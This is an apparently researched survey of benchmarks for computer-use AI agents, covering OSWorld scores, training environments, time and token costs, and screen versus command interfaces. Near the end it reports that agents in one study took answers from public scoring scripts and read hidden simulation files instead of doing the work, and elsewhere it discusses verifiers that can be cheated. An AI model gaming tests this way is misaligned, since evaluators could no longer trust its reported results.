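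*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can finish whole tasks on a real desktop, which takes more than accurate clicks. It has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, in programs for browsing, email, spreadsheets, documents, image editing and coding. Agents need more than one program for 101 of the tasks.

Before each task, a script sets up a virtual machine in a particular state, often halfway through someone's work, with files open and windows arranged. After the agent stops, a program called a verifier inspects the machine. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, for instance, the verifier reads the browser's cookie data, so it doesn't matter which menu the agent used. Thirty tasks are impossible, often because they ask for a feature that doesn't exist, and the agent passes these only if it reports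 that they can't be done.

Xie and colleagues also compared ways of showing the screen to a model. Operating systems keep a text description of the screen, called the accessibility tree, for screen readers and similar aids. It lists elements with their names, positions and sizes. The table gives the percentage of OSWorld tasks that models completed with each kind of input. Where a company had separate models for text and images, the text model used the tree alone and the image model used the other kinds of input.

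| Model | Tree only | Screenshot only | Both | Numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 / GPT-4V | 12.24 | 5.26 | 12.17 | 11.77 |
| GPT-4o | 11.36 | 5.03 | 11.21 | 4.59 |
| Gemini Pro / Pro Vision | 2.37 | 5.80 | 3.48 | 1.06 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 4.81 | 5.40 | 5.10 | 7.79 |

The best agent in these tests was therefore GPT-4 working from the tree alone, without seeing the screen. The tree listed the coordinates of every button as text, so GPT-4 didn't have to locate buttons in an image, which image models did badly. Numbered marks helped some models and hurt others. Xie and colleagues suspect that a screen full of spreadsheet cells has too many marks to be useful.

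Even so, they expected screenshots to work better in the long run, because the tree has problems that better models can't fix. Its quality depends on software makers labelling their buttons. Gou and colleagues cite a survey of a million websites in which 95.9% of home pages had accessibility errors, with an average of 56.8 errors per page. The tree can also be too long. The raw trees in OSWorld ran to millions of tokens, so Xie and colleagues had to filter them. HTML, the code that describes a web page's structure, can take up to ten times as many tokens as a picture of the page.

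By 2026, screenshots were the normal input for computer-use agents. Text is still useful when it is available and accurate, because it can give a long account number exactly or include a paragraph below the edge of the screen. Anthropic offers a separate browser tool that reads the page directly.

### How training improved

Training a model to click requires many screenshots with the correct points marked. Labelling them by hand would be slow, but a browser already has the exact position of every element on a web page. Gou and colleagues used this data to pair elements with descriptions of their appearance ("hollow heart button"), position ("below the Pokémon shirt") or function ("favour the shirt"). They generated the descriptions partly with fixed rules and partly with language models.

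UGround's training data, which included some existing Android data, covered 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots. It contained no desktop programs, yet UGround did about as well on desktop screens as on web pages, presumably because elements such as search boxes look much the same everywhere.

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach an agent to plan a task and recover from mistakes, because clicking practice doesn't teach these skills. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can set up, reset and score thousands of times. Real websites are bad for this because they require logins, limit automated visits and change between attempts. Writing a single practice task by hand takes an expert hours.

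*Gym-Anything* (2026) reduces that work by having AI agents write the setup scripts that turn ordinary software into a practice environment, while other agents check and correct the result. It then uses the environments to train smaller agents on the recorded work of stronger ones, a method called distillation.

*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) creates tasks for reinforcement learning by splitting the work between two AI agents. One builds two virtual machines, the first in the starting state and the second in the state that a correct solution would produce. The other agent writes the verifier, and it sees the task and both machines but not the scripts that built them. If one agent did both jobs, its verifier would tend to check for the steps in its own script instead of the result the user wanted.

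A third agent sends the first two agents back to work until the verifier can distinguish a machine on which the task is finished from one on which it isn't. Language models then vote on whether the task is clear and hard to cheat on, and a strong model attempts it to confirm that it can be solved.

This produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments. Sixteen of the environments are desktop programs and 94 are imitation websites, which software can fill with any data. For example, the same imitation mail program can open with an empty inbox, a handful of urgent threads or a huge backlog.

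For each task, the verifier gives attempt $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. Training then uses the attempt's advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score of all attempts at the task and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores. With scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the actions in the first attempt more likely and those in the last less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, there is nothing to learn from the comparison, so a task has to be hard enough to fail and easy enough to solve sometimes.

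Wang and colleagues first trained two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on successful runs by Claude, then used reinforcement learning on 10,858 of the tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, the smaller model's score rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, a browser benchmark outside the training data, their scores rose by only 3.7 and 2.0 percentage points.

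The difference suggests that some of the improvement is specific to familiar kinds of software. Wang and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, since going from 10 to 80 environments brought gains that more practice in the same environments did not. *SoftwareGym* (2026) gives better evidence that practice transfers to other software. Its agent trained on artificial software and on no data from OSWorld's programs, yet the share of OSWorld tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 41.4% to 57.0%.

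### OSWorld scores since 2024

Progress on OSWorld has been fast. The 2026 figures below are from The Decoder, except for the top score, which is from Aggarwal and colleagues.

| Agent | Year | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision, screenshots only | 2024 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4, accessibility tree only | 2024 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 72.1 |
| *Human reference* | 2024 | 72.4 |
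| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 83.4 |
| Highest reported score among four mid-2026 models | 2026 | 86.1 |

The four models in the last row, Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored between 78.7% and 86.1%. For agents that work from the screen, the fair starting point is 5.8% rather than the usual 12%, which makes the improvement even larger.

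The human reference comes from computer science students who had never used the programs or seen the tasks before. An agent that beats it does better than a capable beginner, but may still do worse than someone who has used the programs for years.

Small differences between models' scores also mean little, because the harness and settings affect the result. The Decoder reports a score of 78.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Wang and colleagues list the same model at 72.9%.

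Newer models score higher still. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the OSWorld tasks that depend on live websites and chose 50 of the remaining 295 to represent the full set. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 91.6% on these 50 tasks, counting partial credit. Scores this high leave little room to tell the best agents apart on OSWorld.

One response is to grade the same kind of work more closely. *OSWorld-Pro* divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether the agent achieved each one. Dong reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

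### What OSWorld 2.0 adds

The other response is to set harder tasks. The typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, while the median for the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim on an outdated company website. It must follow a PDF guide, collect receipts from an inbox and charges from a bank account, and find an employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

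To make this repeatable, the benchmark runs its own copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. A language model plays the user and answers questions using a fixed set of facts. Verifiers check an average of 27 points per task and give partial credit. The benchmark's builders also looked for ways to cheat the verifiers. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route, a verifier might check only the places along the way and so accept a driving route.

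When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available credit, so it got about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed to finish. GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% of the credit but completed only 13.0% of the tasks. Longer tasks were much harder. Two of the stronger models completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

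The agents failed because they forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Clicking was rarely the cause. Many of these failures involved information that was on the computer but not on the screen. For example, an agent that read the inbox at the start won't know about a new email unless it looks again. Agents also spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

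These results are already out of date. Later in 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues tested newer models on 52 of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9%. That score includes partial credit, so the comparable June result is 54.8%, not 20.6%. The two sets of tasks differ, but this is still a large gain for a few months.

### A separate machine or the user's own

Benchmarks use virtual machines because a script can restore them to the same state before every attempt. For everyday work, a separate machine also keeps an agent's mistakes away from the user's files, but it starts without those files or the user's logins, so someone would have to sign in to the calendar before the agent could move the budget meeting.

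In March 2026, Anthropic let Claude work on the user's own computer instead. The launch post, quoted in PetaPixel's *‘Claude, Resize These Photos’* (2026), describes a research preview for Macs in which Claude opens apps, uses the browser and fills in spreadsheets. Users can send it tasks from a phone. *You Can Now Let Claude Take Over Your Computer* (Small, 2026) reports that Claude asks for permission first and that Anthropic blocks some apps with sensitive data by default.

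A shared computer normally has one pointer and one keyboard, so at first the agent and the user got in each other's way. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* that since September, Claude has been able to work in a background window, and that it waits for the user to stop typing if it needs the keyboard. The feature now also runs on Windows.

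According to Digital Trends' *Claude can now use your computer while you get other things done*, Claude first looks for a connector, such as the one for Gmail, then tries the browser, and operates other programs through the screen only if neither works. This leaves screen control for programs such as internal dashboards, specialised office tools and old payroll software.

Google added a similar feature to its Gemini app for Macs in 2026, initially for paying adults in the United States. According to TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac*, Gemini also works in a background window, and users choose what it can access. It makes a temporary copy of every file it touches but deletes the copy when the user starts a new task or after 24 hours, so users need another backup to undo damage they notice later.

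## How slow and costly is work through a screen?

Moving the budget meeting took eight runs of the model with a mouse and five through the calendar's API. Counting runs gives only half the answer, because some runs take much longer than others. If a step is one run of the model plus the actions it requests, the time for a task is

$$T = N \times (t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{env}})$$

where $N$ is the number of steps, $t_{\text{model}}$ is the model's average time per step, and $t_{\text{env}}$ is the average time the computer needs to carry out the actions and return a screenshot. In the CUA-Speedrun tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra on a low reasoning setting averaged 5.86 steps per OSWorld task, with 12.9 seconds for the model and 2.4 for the computer in each step. That comes to about 90 seconds.

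*OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, reports average steps and average seconds per step separately. The last column is their product, so it is approximate.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Steps | Seconds per step | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 314 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4 | 31.5 | 20.8 | 655 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.8 | 35.7 | 33.0 | 1,178 |
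| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 25.4 | 9.0 | 229 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 10.9 | 67.0 | 9.7 | 650 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small model EvoCUA-8B took about the same time, because EvoCUA took many quick steps and Claude took fewer, slower ones. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, but it failed five tasks out of six.

### Why a GUI adds steps

An API call can include every value at once. A GUI spreads the same operation over a menu, a window, several fields and a button, and the model can't click a button in a window that hasn't opened yet. Each time the screen changes, the model needs a new screenshot and another run.

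*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) measures how many steps OSWorld tasks need. Two graduate students worked out a short route through each of the 369 tasks by hand, and the paper reports each route's length both in single actions and in groups of actions that need only one screenshot. Spreadsheet tasks took 13.2 actions on average but only 4.5 groups, because the cells don't move while a person types. The reduction was smaller for Chrome tasks, from 5.8 actions to 4.3 groups, because pages and pop-ups keep changing.

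The paper's best-known result is that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. This isn't a direct count. It comes from an efficiency score,

$$\text{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \, \frac{h_i}{a_i}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\bar{f}}{S}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $r_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and 0 if it failed, $h_i$ and $a_i$ are the human and agent step counts, $\bar{f}$ is the average number of steps on failed tasks, and $S$ is the step limit. The best agent completed 41.4% of the tasks and scored 15.6% against single actions and 9.6% against groups. Dividing 41.4 by those scores gives 2.7 and 4.3. But the second bracket lowers the score for steps wasted on failures, so the ratios overstate the extra steps on tasks that the agent completed. If failed attempts had used half the limit on average, the 2.7 would shrink to about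 1.3.

In *UI-CUBE* (2025), people took 5.6 steps on simple tasks and 41.4 on complex ones. Agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on the simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on the complex ones.

An agent can be slow even when it takes no extra steps. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests small operations on single interface elements. Models given numbered marks on the screen typically needed no more steps than a person, but even the fastest agent tested, GPT-5.4 mini with these marks, took 3.7 times as long. The slowest, GPT-5 mini with plain screenshots, took 21.5 times as long, averaging 72 seconds on operations that take a person about three.

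### Where the seconds and tokens go

Model calls take up most of the time. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two leading open-source agents of 2025, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. Both call a large model more than once per step, to plan an action and to judge the plan or its result. These calls took 87% of Agent S2's time and 97% of GTA1's. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took about 3% and 1%.

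Steps also got slower as a task went on, with late steps taking up to three times as long as early ones. The harness sent the whole history with every call, so the model had to process a longer prompt each time. If every step adds $s$ tokens to the history, a task of $N$ steps makes the model read

$$s + 2s + \dots + Ns = \frac{s\,N(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. That is $55s$ for 10 steps and $1{,}275s$ for 50, so five times the steps means 23 times the reading. A screenshot makes $s$ large, whereas an API result may be a few lines of text. GTA1's planning calls read 87 million tokens and wrote 10 million. Each written token cost four times as much, but reading still made up two thirds of the planning bill.

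Caching makes repeated text and images cheaper. A harness can also keep only the last few screenshots, so that the total amount the model reads grows in proportion to the number of steps. In tests of agents that could use both a GUI and MCP tools, *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) found that token use depended mainly on the number of screenshots kept. Leaving out the screenshot after a successful tool call saved few tokens on its own. It barely affected accuracy, because the tool had already returned its result as text.

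Replacing screenshots with text doesn't always save time or tokens. In Abhyankar and colleagues' tests, generating the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen, took 3 to 26 seconds, and the tree could add thousands of tokens to every prompt.

Errors are the other large source of delay and cost. When GTA1 was asked to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome, it wasted 72 of its 100 steps in loops. In the worst loop, the planning model repeatedly gave the correct instruction to click the list of search engines, but the separate grounding model kept returning coordinates near the browser's tabs. That loop took 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

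### Timing agents on identical machines

Abhyankar and colleagues' agents could take 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a person under 30 seconds. Newer agents are much faster, but published times are hard to compare because the machines, harnesses and network connections differ. Aggarwal and colleagues built CUA-Speedrun to remove those differences. Every agent works on the same kind of virtual machine, hosted by the same cloud company, with a 1920 × 1080 screen. Timing runs from when the agent receives its instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit, so it excludes the harness's preparation of the machine and the verifier's check of the result. The recorded cost covers calls to the model, but not machine rental.

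Running the full benchmark for every agent would be expensive, so Aggarwal and colleagues chose smaller sets of tasks. They looked for tasks on which earlier models' scores followed the same patterns as on the full benchmark, and avoided near-duplicates. To check a set, they left one model out, chose the tasks using the others, and compared the missing model's score on the small set with its score on the full one. They used the smallest set that reliably kept the models in nearly the same order, which was 50 of 295 tasks for OSWorld and 52 of 63 for OSWorld 2.0. The 50-task estimates were off by 2.2 percentage points on average, so small differences between agents' scores are unreliable.

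The tests covered 56 configurations on OSWorld and 21 on OSWorld 2.0. A configuration is a model with a particular harness and reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning the model writes before it acts. The table shows average results per task, and the scores include partial credit.

| Model and effort | OSWorld score (%) | Seconds | Cost (US dollars) | OSWorld 2.0 score (%) | Seconds | Cost (US dollars) |
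|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8 | 90 | 0.53 | 68.2 | 904 | 6.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 89.6 | 101 | 0.64 | 75.0 | 914 | 7.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 91.6 | 127 | 0.71 | 76.9 | 1,237 | 8.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6 | 127 | 0.11 | 35.3 | 1,387 | 1.88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6 | 250 | 0.22 | 59.9 | 2,052 | 2.92 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6 | 86 | 0.39 | 52.1 | 1,386 | 10.01 |
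| Kimi K3, max | 89.6 | 444 | 0.50 | 28.5 | 4,825 | 5.63 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal | 61.6 | 264 | 0.08 | 34.0 | 1,516 | 0.39 |

On OSWorld, Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) matched the score and time of Astra (xhigh) for less than a sixth of the price, but on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0 it scored less than half as much as Astra. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, came within two points of the top score on OSWorld but fell far behind on OSWorld 2.0, where it took 80 minutes per task. Its harness keeps only three screenshots at a time, which may hurt it on long tasks, though the tests don't isolate that effect.

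The best agents are no longer slow by human standards on these tasks. The students who provided OSWorld's human reference took a median of 112 seconds, while Astra took a mean of 90, although the students were new to the programs and did the full set of tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra (high) took about 15 minutes per task, while the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. However, the agent often left part of the work undone, which someone would have to find and finish.

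Average times also hide cases in which a few seconds matter. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that a countdown link or a prompt shown while a computer starts up can disappear before the agent acts. It also recommends reporting the cost per verified success, including the machine and the checking, alongside the cost per attempt. Astra (low) fully completed 87.2% of its OSWorld attempts at 53 cents per attempt, or 61 cents per completed task, counting only model calls.

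### More reasoning can save time

A model that writes more before each action should take longer, unless it then needs fewer actions. Aggarwal and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview the same 50 OSWorld tasks at three levels of effort:

| Effort | Score (%) | Model responses | Seconds per response | Total seconds | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.6 | 56.0 | 8.8 | 492 | 1.40 |
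| Medium | 57.6 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 268 | 0.59 |
| High | 59.6 | 37.9 | 8.9 | 337 | 0.81 |

The model was faster, cheaper and more accurate at medium effort than at low effort. It generated over four times as many tokens per response, but the time per response hardly changed, and nearly all the time saved came from needing fewer responses. At low effort, the model kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations instead of typing it. High effort scored two points more than medium but took 69 seconds longer.

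The effect of raising the effort setting depends on how often the model goes wrong at low effort. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at low effort, and medium effort doubled its time and cost for little or no gain in score. On OSWorld 2.0, medium effort raised its score by 25 points, while high effort added another 0.3 points and took 49% more time. A developer therefore has to test the setting on tasks like the ones the agent will do.

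### Faster screenshots made Astra slower

Based on the time formula, shortening the software's delay should be another easy way to save time. The standard OSWorld software takes 2.5 to 2.8 seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot, including a fixed two-second pause. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the pause and sped up the rest, which cut the delay to under 30 milliseconds. They then ran Astra (low) five times with each version.

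Removing the fixed pause cut the computer's processing time, not counting pauses the model requested, from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. But total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0, and the score barely changed. The fixed pause had been giving programs time to open their menus and windows. Without it, Astra often received a screenshot taken before anything had changed, as with the "Save As" window in the previous section, and had to take another. Its steps per task rose from 5.86 to 8.20, which added 18.2 seconds of agent time, and the pauses it requested added another 3.6 seconds. Together these increases exceeded the 12.3 seconds saved, and the price per task rose from 53 to 91 cents.

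In principle, a model could request a wait of a tenth of a second whenever it opens a window. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the result to training, since current models haven't been trained on computers that respond this fast. Until they are, a harness that waits for the screen to settle before taking a screenshot would probably work better than one that returns screenshots sooner.

### Several actions in one response

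Grouping actions reduces the number of steps. By default, Astra can click a field, type a name and press Enter in a single response. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra (xhigh) to one action per screenshot, its score stayed at 91.6%, but the average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

The agent that took one action per step needed more than twice as many steps as the agent that could group actions, 16.5 compared with 7.1. Its steps were shorter, at about 11 seconds instead of 18, so total time rose by only 44%. The single-action agent took longer even though it performed fewer actions, 16.5 compared with 19.9, because it had to stop and look at the screen after each one.

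Good planning can save more than grouping alone. In one spreadsheet task, Astra successfully cleaned up a column of film titles in all five attempts. In the longest attempt, it entered formulas for successive rows, which took seven steps and 97 seconds. In the shortest, it selected the whole column, filled it with one formula and saved the file, which took two steps and 40 seconds.

Allowing several tool calls per response doesn't help every model. For Kimi K3 at maximum effort, it cut the time from 606 to 444 seconds and raised the score by four points. At high effort, it added 53 seconds and lowered the score by two points. Grouping actions helps only if the model correctly predicts what the screen will look like after each one.

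### The 45-fold claim

Innocent (2026), in *Computer Use vs Structured APIs*, writes that operating a browser through the screen is roughly 45 times as expensive as using the same vendor's API. This developers' guide appeared on the website of Apidog, which makes software for testing APIs.

The 45x figure in Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* comes from a single task. In an admin panel for an imaginary shop, an agent had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept that customer's pending reviews and mark an order as delivered. One Claude Sonnet agent used screenshots and clicks, and another called the functions behind the panel's buttons.

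| | Screen | API |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3 | 5 |
| Steps or calls | 53 | 8 |
| Seconds | 1,003 | 19.7 |
| Input tokens | 550,976 | 12,151 |
| Output tokens | 37,962 | 934 |

The ratio of 45 is for input tokens, not dollars. It is imprecise because it comes from only three runs through the screen. The lowest and highest token counts, 407,000 and 751,000, would give ratios of about 33 and 62. Reflex used one browser harness and warns that others may behave differently.

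Reflex also has an interest in the result, because it sells software that generates this kind of API from an application's code. The API agent therefore had a small set of functions that matched the panel exactly, which few outside services offer. Reflex itself says that agents that use the screen remain the right choice for software that a company can't modify.

The comparison understates the work needed to use the screen. Given the same short instructions as the API agent, the screen agent accepted one of four pending reviews and never scrolled down to the others. The API agent didn't need to scroll, because the API's reply listed every matching review. The screen agent succeeded only after Reflex wrote a 14-step guide to the panel, and the token count doesn't include the work of writing it.

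### Comparisons with more tasks

Larger tests show a smaller gap. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on 729 tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software projects, and ERPNext for company records. One agent used a browser, and the other wrote terminal commands that called each system's API. The researchers work for ServiceNow, so they too have an interest in the result, but they used far more tasks and four different models.

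| Model | Browser success (%) | Browser cost (US dollars) | Terminal success (%) | Terminal cost (US dollars) | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2 | 3.29 | 72.7 | 0.56 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9 | 3.97 | 78.7 | 1.22 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 | 0.43 | 73.5 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9 | 0.69 | 77.5 | 0.09 | 7.7 |

For individual systems, the ratio ranged from 1.3 for GPT-5.4 on GitLab to about 11 for Gemini on ERPNext. Two smaller open models had overall ratios of 4.9 and 3.6. The browser agent could read accessibility trees as well as screenshots, so these figures don't isolate the effect of using screenshots.

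The difference in token use also depended on the type of task. Averaged over the four models, filling in a new ServiceNow form took 513,000 tokens in the browser and 42,000 in the terminal, a ratio of 12. The highest ratio for any type of task was about 21, less than half of Reflex's figure. For sorting a list, the terminal agent used more tokens than the browser agent, possibly because it kept refetching the list to check the order.

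The gap in time is similar. In OpenComputer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the same 343 tasks through the screen and through commands. It averaged 622 seconds through the screen, 4.4 times the 141 seconds it averaged through commands. GPT-5.4 took 288 seconds through the screen, less than half of Claude's time with the same interface. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) chose 45 phone tasks to favour commands, yet agents that used the screen took only 1.7 times as many steps as agents that used commands (18.6 compared with 10.7).

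At least for business systems like these, two to eight times the cost is therefore a better general estimate than 45 times. The ratio can reach 45 when a ready-made function does exactly what the task requires and the screen agent has to page through long lists. The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of interface. In Bechard and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 in a browser cost 43 cents per task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a terminal cost 56 cents, while the two completed about the same share of tasks.

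## Do agents fail more often through a screen than through commands?

Commands are usually cheaper and faster than clicks, and the early view was that they are also more reliable. In *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) argued that an API has a fixed definition that its owner can test, whereas a screen's layout can change without warning. Screens made for people also contain duplicate controls and distractions. A task done through a GUI takes many small decisions, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. They concluded that GUI agents were often not yet ready for production use.

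This judgement came from reasoning rather than measured success rates, but measurements from the time mostly agreed with it. In *Beyond Browsing* (2025), which Bechard and colleagues summarise, agents with access to APIs did better on WebArena's website tasks than agents that could only browse, and agents with both did best. In *Programming with Pixels* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck had agents program by clicking and typing in a code editor. These agents came close to specialised agents with tools made for the job, and sometimes beat them, but they did significantly better when they could call the editor's functions directly instead of finding them on the screen. Only one of the models, Claude, performed well.

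Such comparisons are hard to interpret when the two kinds of agent have different tasks, starting points or checks.

### The same 440 tasks through both routes

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed those differences. They prepared 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, such as the sound editor Audacity and the 3D design program FreeCAD. They rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired result, without naming menus or commands, and dropped tasks that depended on one interface. Both kinds of agent got the same instruction and starting state, and the same verifier checked the result.

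The screen agents received screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type. The command agents used skills, which here are sets of typed commands for one program, packaged with instructions. The skills came from CLI-Anything, a project that gives desktop programs a command-line interface.

The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks and took 455.8 seconds on average. The best command agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 48.2% and averaged 188.1 seconds. The command agent was more than twice as fast, but it failed more often, the opposite of what the early view predicted.

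The gap is wider when the same model uses both interfaces. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of tasks through the screen and 24.3% through commands, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% and 24.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 49.1% and 25.2%. The harness changed along with the interface, so the interface may not account for the whole gap.

The table gives the percentage of tasks passed for each kind of work. The task counts follow from the percentages. The text below explains the last column.

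| Kind of work | Tasks | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Commands, GPT-5.5 | Repaired commands, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 51 | 47.1 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| Audio | 49 | 73.5 | 42.9 | 81.6 |
| Notes and references | 49 | 42.9 | 22.4 | 81.6 |
| 3D design | 49 | 46.9 | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| Graphics debugging | 41 | 51.2 | 9.8 | 48.8 |
| Documents | 39 | 51.3 | 64.1 | 56.4 |
| Video and streaming | 38 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 86.8 |
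| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61.1 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
| Presentations | 32 | 78.1 | 46.9 | 65.6 |
| Video calls | 20 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 95.0 |
| Game development | 19 | 84.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Web browsing | 17 | 88.2 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| All | 440 | 59.1 | 48.2 | 69.3 |

Results varied less through the screen (43% to 88%) than through the original commands (10% to 100%). A program's own interface offers nearly everything the program can do, while a set of commands is limited to what its developer included.

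Command agents did well when the result was a structure of named parts, even if the task looked visual. One task was to draw a four-page diagram with labelled boxes and a few connecting lines. Every command agent passed, because a command can add a box with a given label directly. Every screen agent failed. The ones whose runs Zhou and colleagues describe ran out of steps with most of the pages unfinished. But in Audacity, every screen agent managed to add four chapter labels to a recording, while every command agent failed because the commands couldn't reliably save labels in the project file.

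### What the commands couldn't do

To measure how much the commands left out, Zhou and colleagues had Codex compare the checks in the verifiers with the code behind the skills. A check counted as covered only if a skill could reliably produce the exact state that the verifier reads, whatever the skill's documentation promised. The original skills covered 37.6% of the checks. (The agent could still pass 48.2% of tasks, because tasks and checks are different units and a partly covered check may be good enough for a particular task.)

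Codex then repaired the skills and tested them against the real verifiers until they covered every check. With the repaired skills, the same agent passed 69.3% of the tasks in an average of 162.6 seconds. On tasks in note-taking and reference software, its success rate rose from 22% to 82%. It passed three fewer document tasks and two fewer spreadsheet tasks, which could easily be chance.

The 69.3% is an upper bound on what this agent would have achieved with fuller coverage, because the test guided the repairs. Developers who write skills for real users don't know in advance what the users will ask for, and the repaired skills might do much worse on new tasks. The result shows that missing operations accounted for a large part of the original deficit, but it doesn't show that commands beat screens by ten points, because the screen agent had no comparable help.

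Missing operations caused only some of the failures. Even with every check covered, the agent failed 31% of the tasks, because it still had to choose the right commands and combine them correctly.

### The ban on free programming

An agent at a terminal can often get around a missing command by writing a short program that edits the file itself. Zhou and colleagues used the agents' prompts to forbid this. Command agents were allowed to look at files but not to change them with Python or other general tools, and if no skill fitted the task, they had to report that the task was impossible. The prompts also barred screen agents from opening a terminal and typing code into it.

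Without the ban, the study would partly have measured how well the models write code. But the ban also removed one of the main advantages of a terminal, so 48.2% is probably too low for a command agent in normal use. Zhou and colleagues say their results don't describe agents with unrestricted tools, which can mix screenshots, scripts and APIs.

Letting agents program freely also creates a problem for benchmarks. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compares a fixed list of tools with an open shell in a simulated company. During development, agents with a shell took answers from the scoring scripts, which were in a public code repository. They also read the files that defined their simulated coworkers instead of contacting the coworkers. The researchers blocked the repository and encrypted the files before the reported runs. An unrestricted terminal agent's score is therefore hard to trust unless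 someone has checked how the agent reached its answers.

### Newer models and a smaller gap

Bechard and colleagues did let agents program freely in a terminal, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly more successful there than in the browser (results in the previous section).

Other results suggest the difference is shrinking. According to the 2026 paper by Aggarwal and Welleck, later work on *Programming with Pixels* found that the gap between screen-only agents and agents with API help narrowed from one generation of Claude to the next. They also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from NeoCognition, on which the strongest agents succeeded at least as often through GUIs as through APIs. They give no figures for either result.

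They do give figures for their own comparison, from November 2026. For four research competitions, they built software in which an agent moves through a virtual building, navigates by asking a guide for directions, or marks objects in 3D scans and videos. They then offered the same operations as text functions and ran the same model on both versions. Each competition has its own measure of success, on a scale from 0 to 100.

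| Task | API | GUI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation from a description | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Navigation with a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Marking parts of a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| Marking objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

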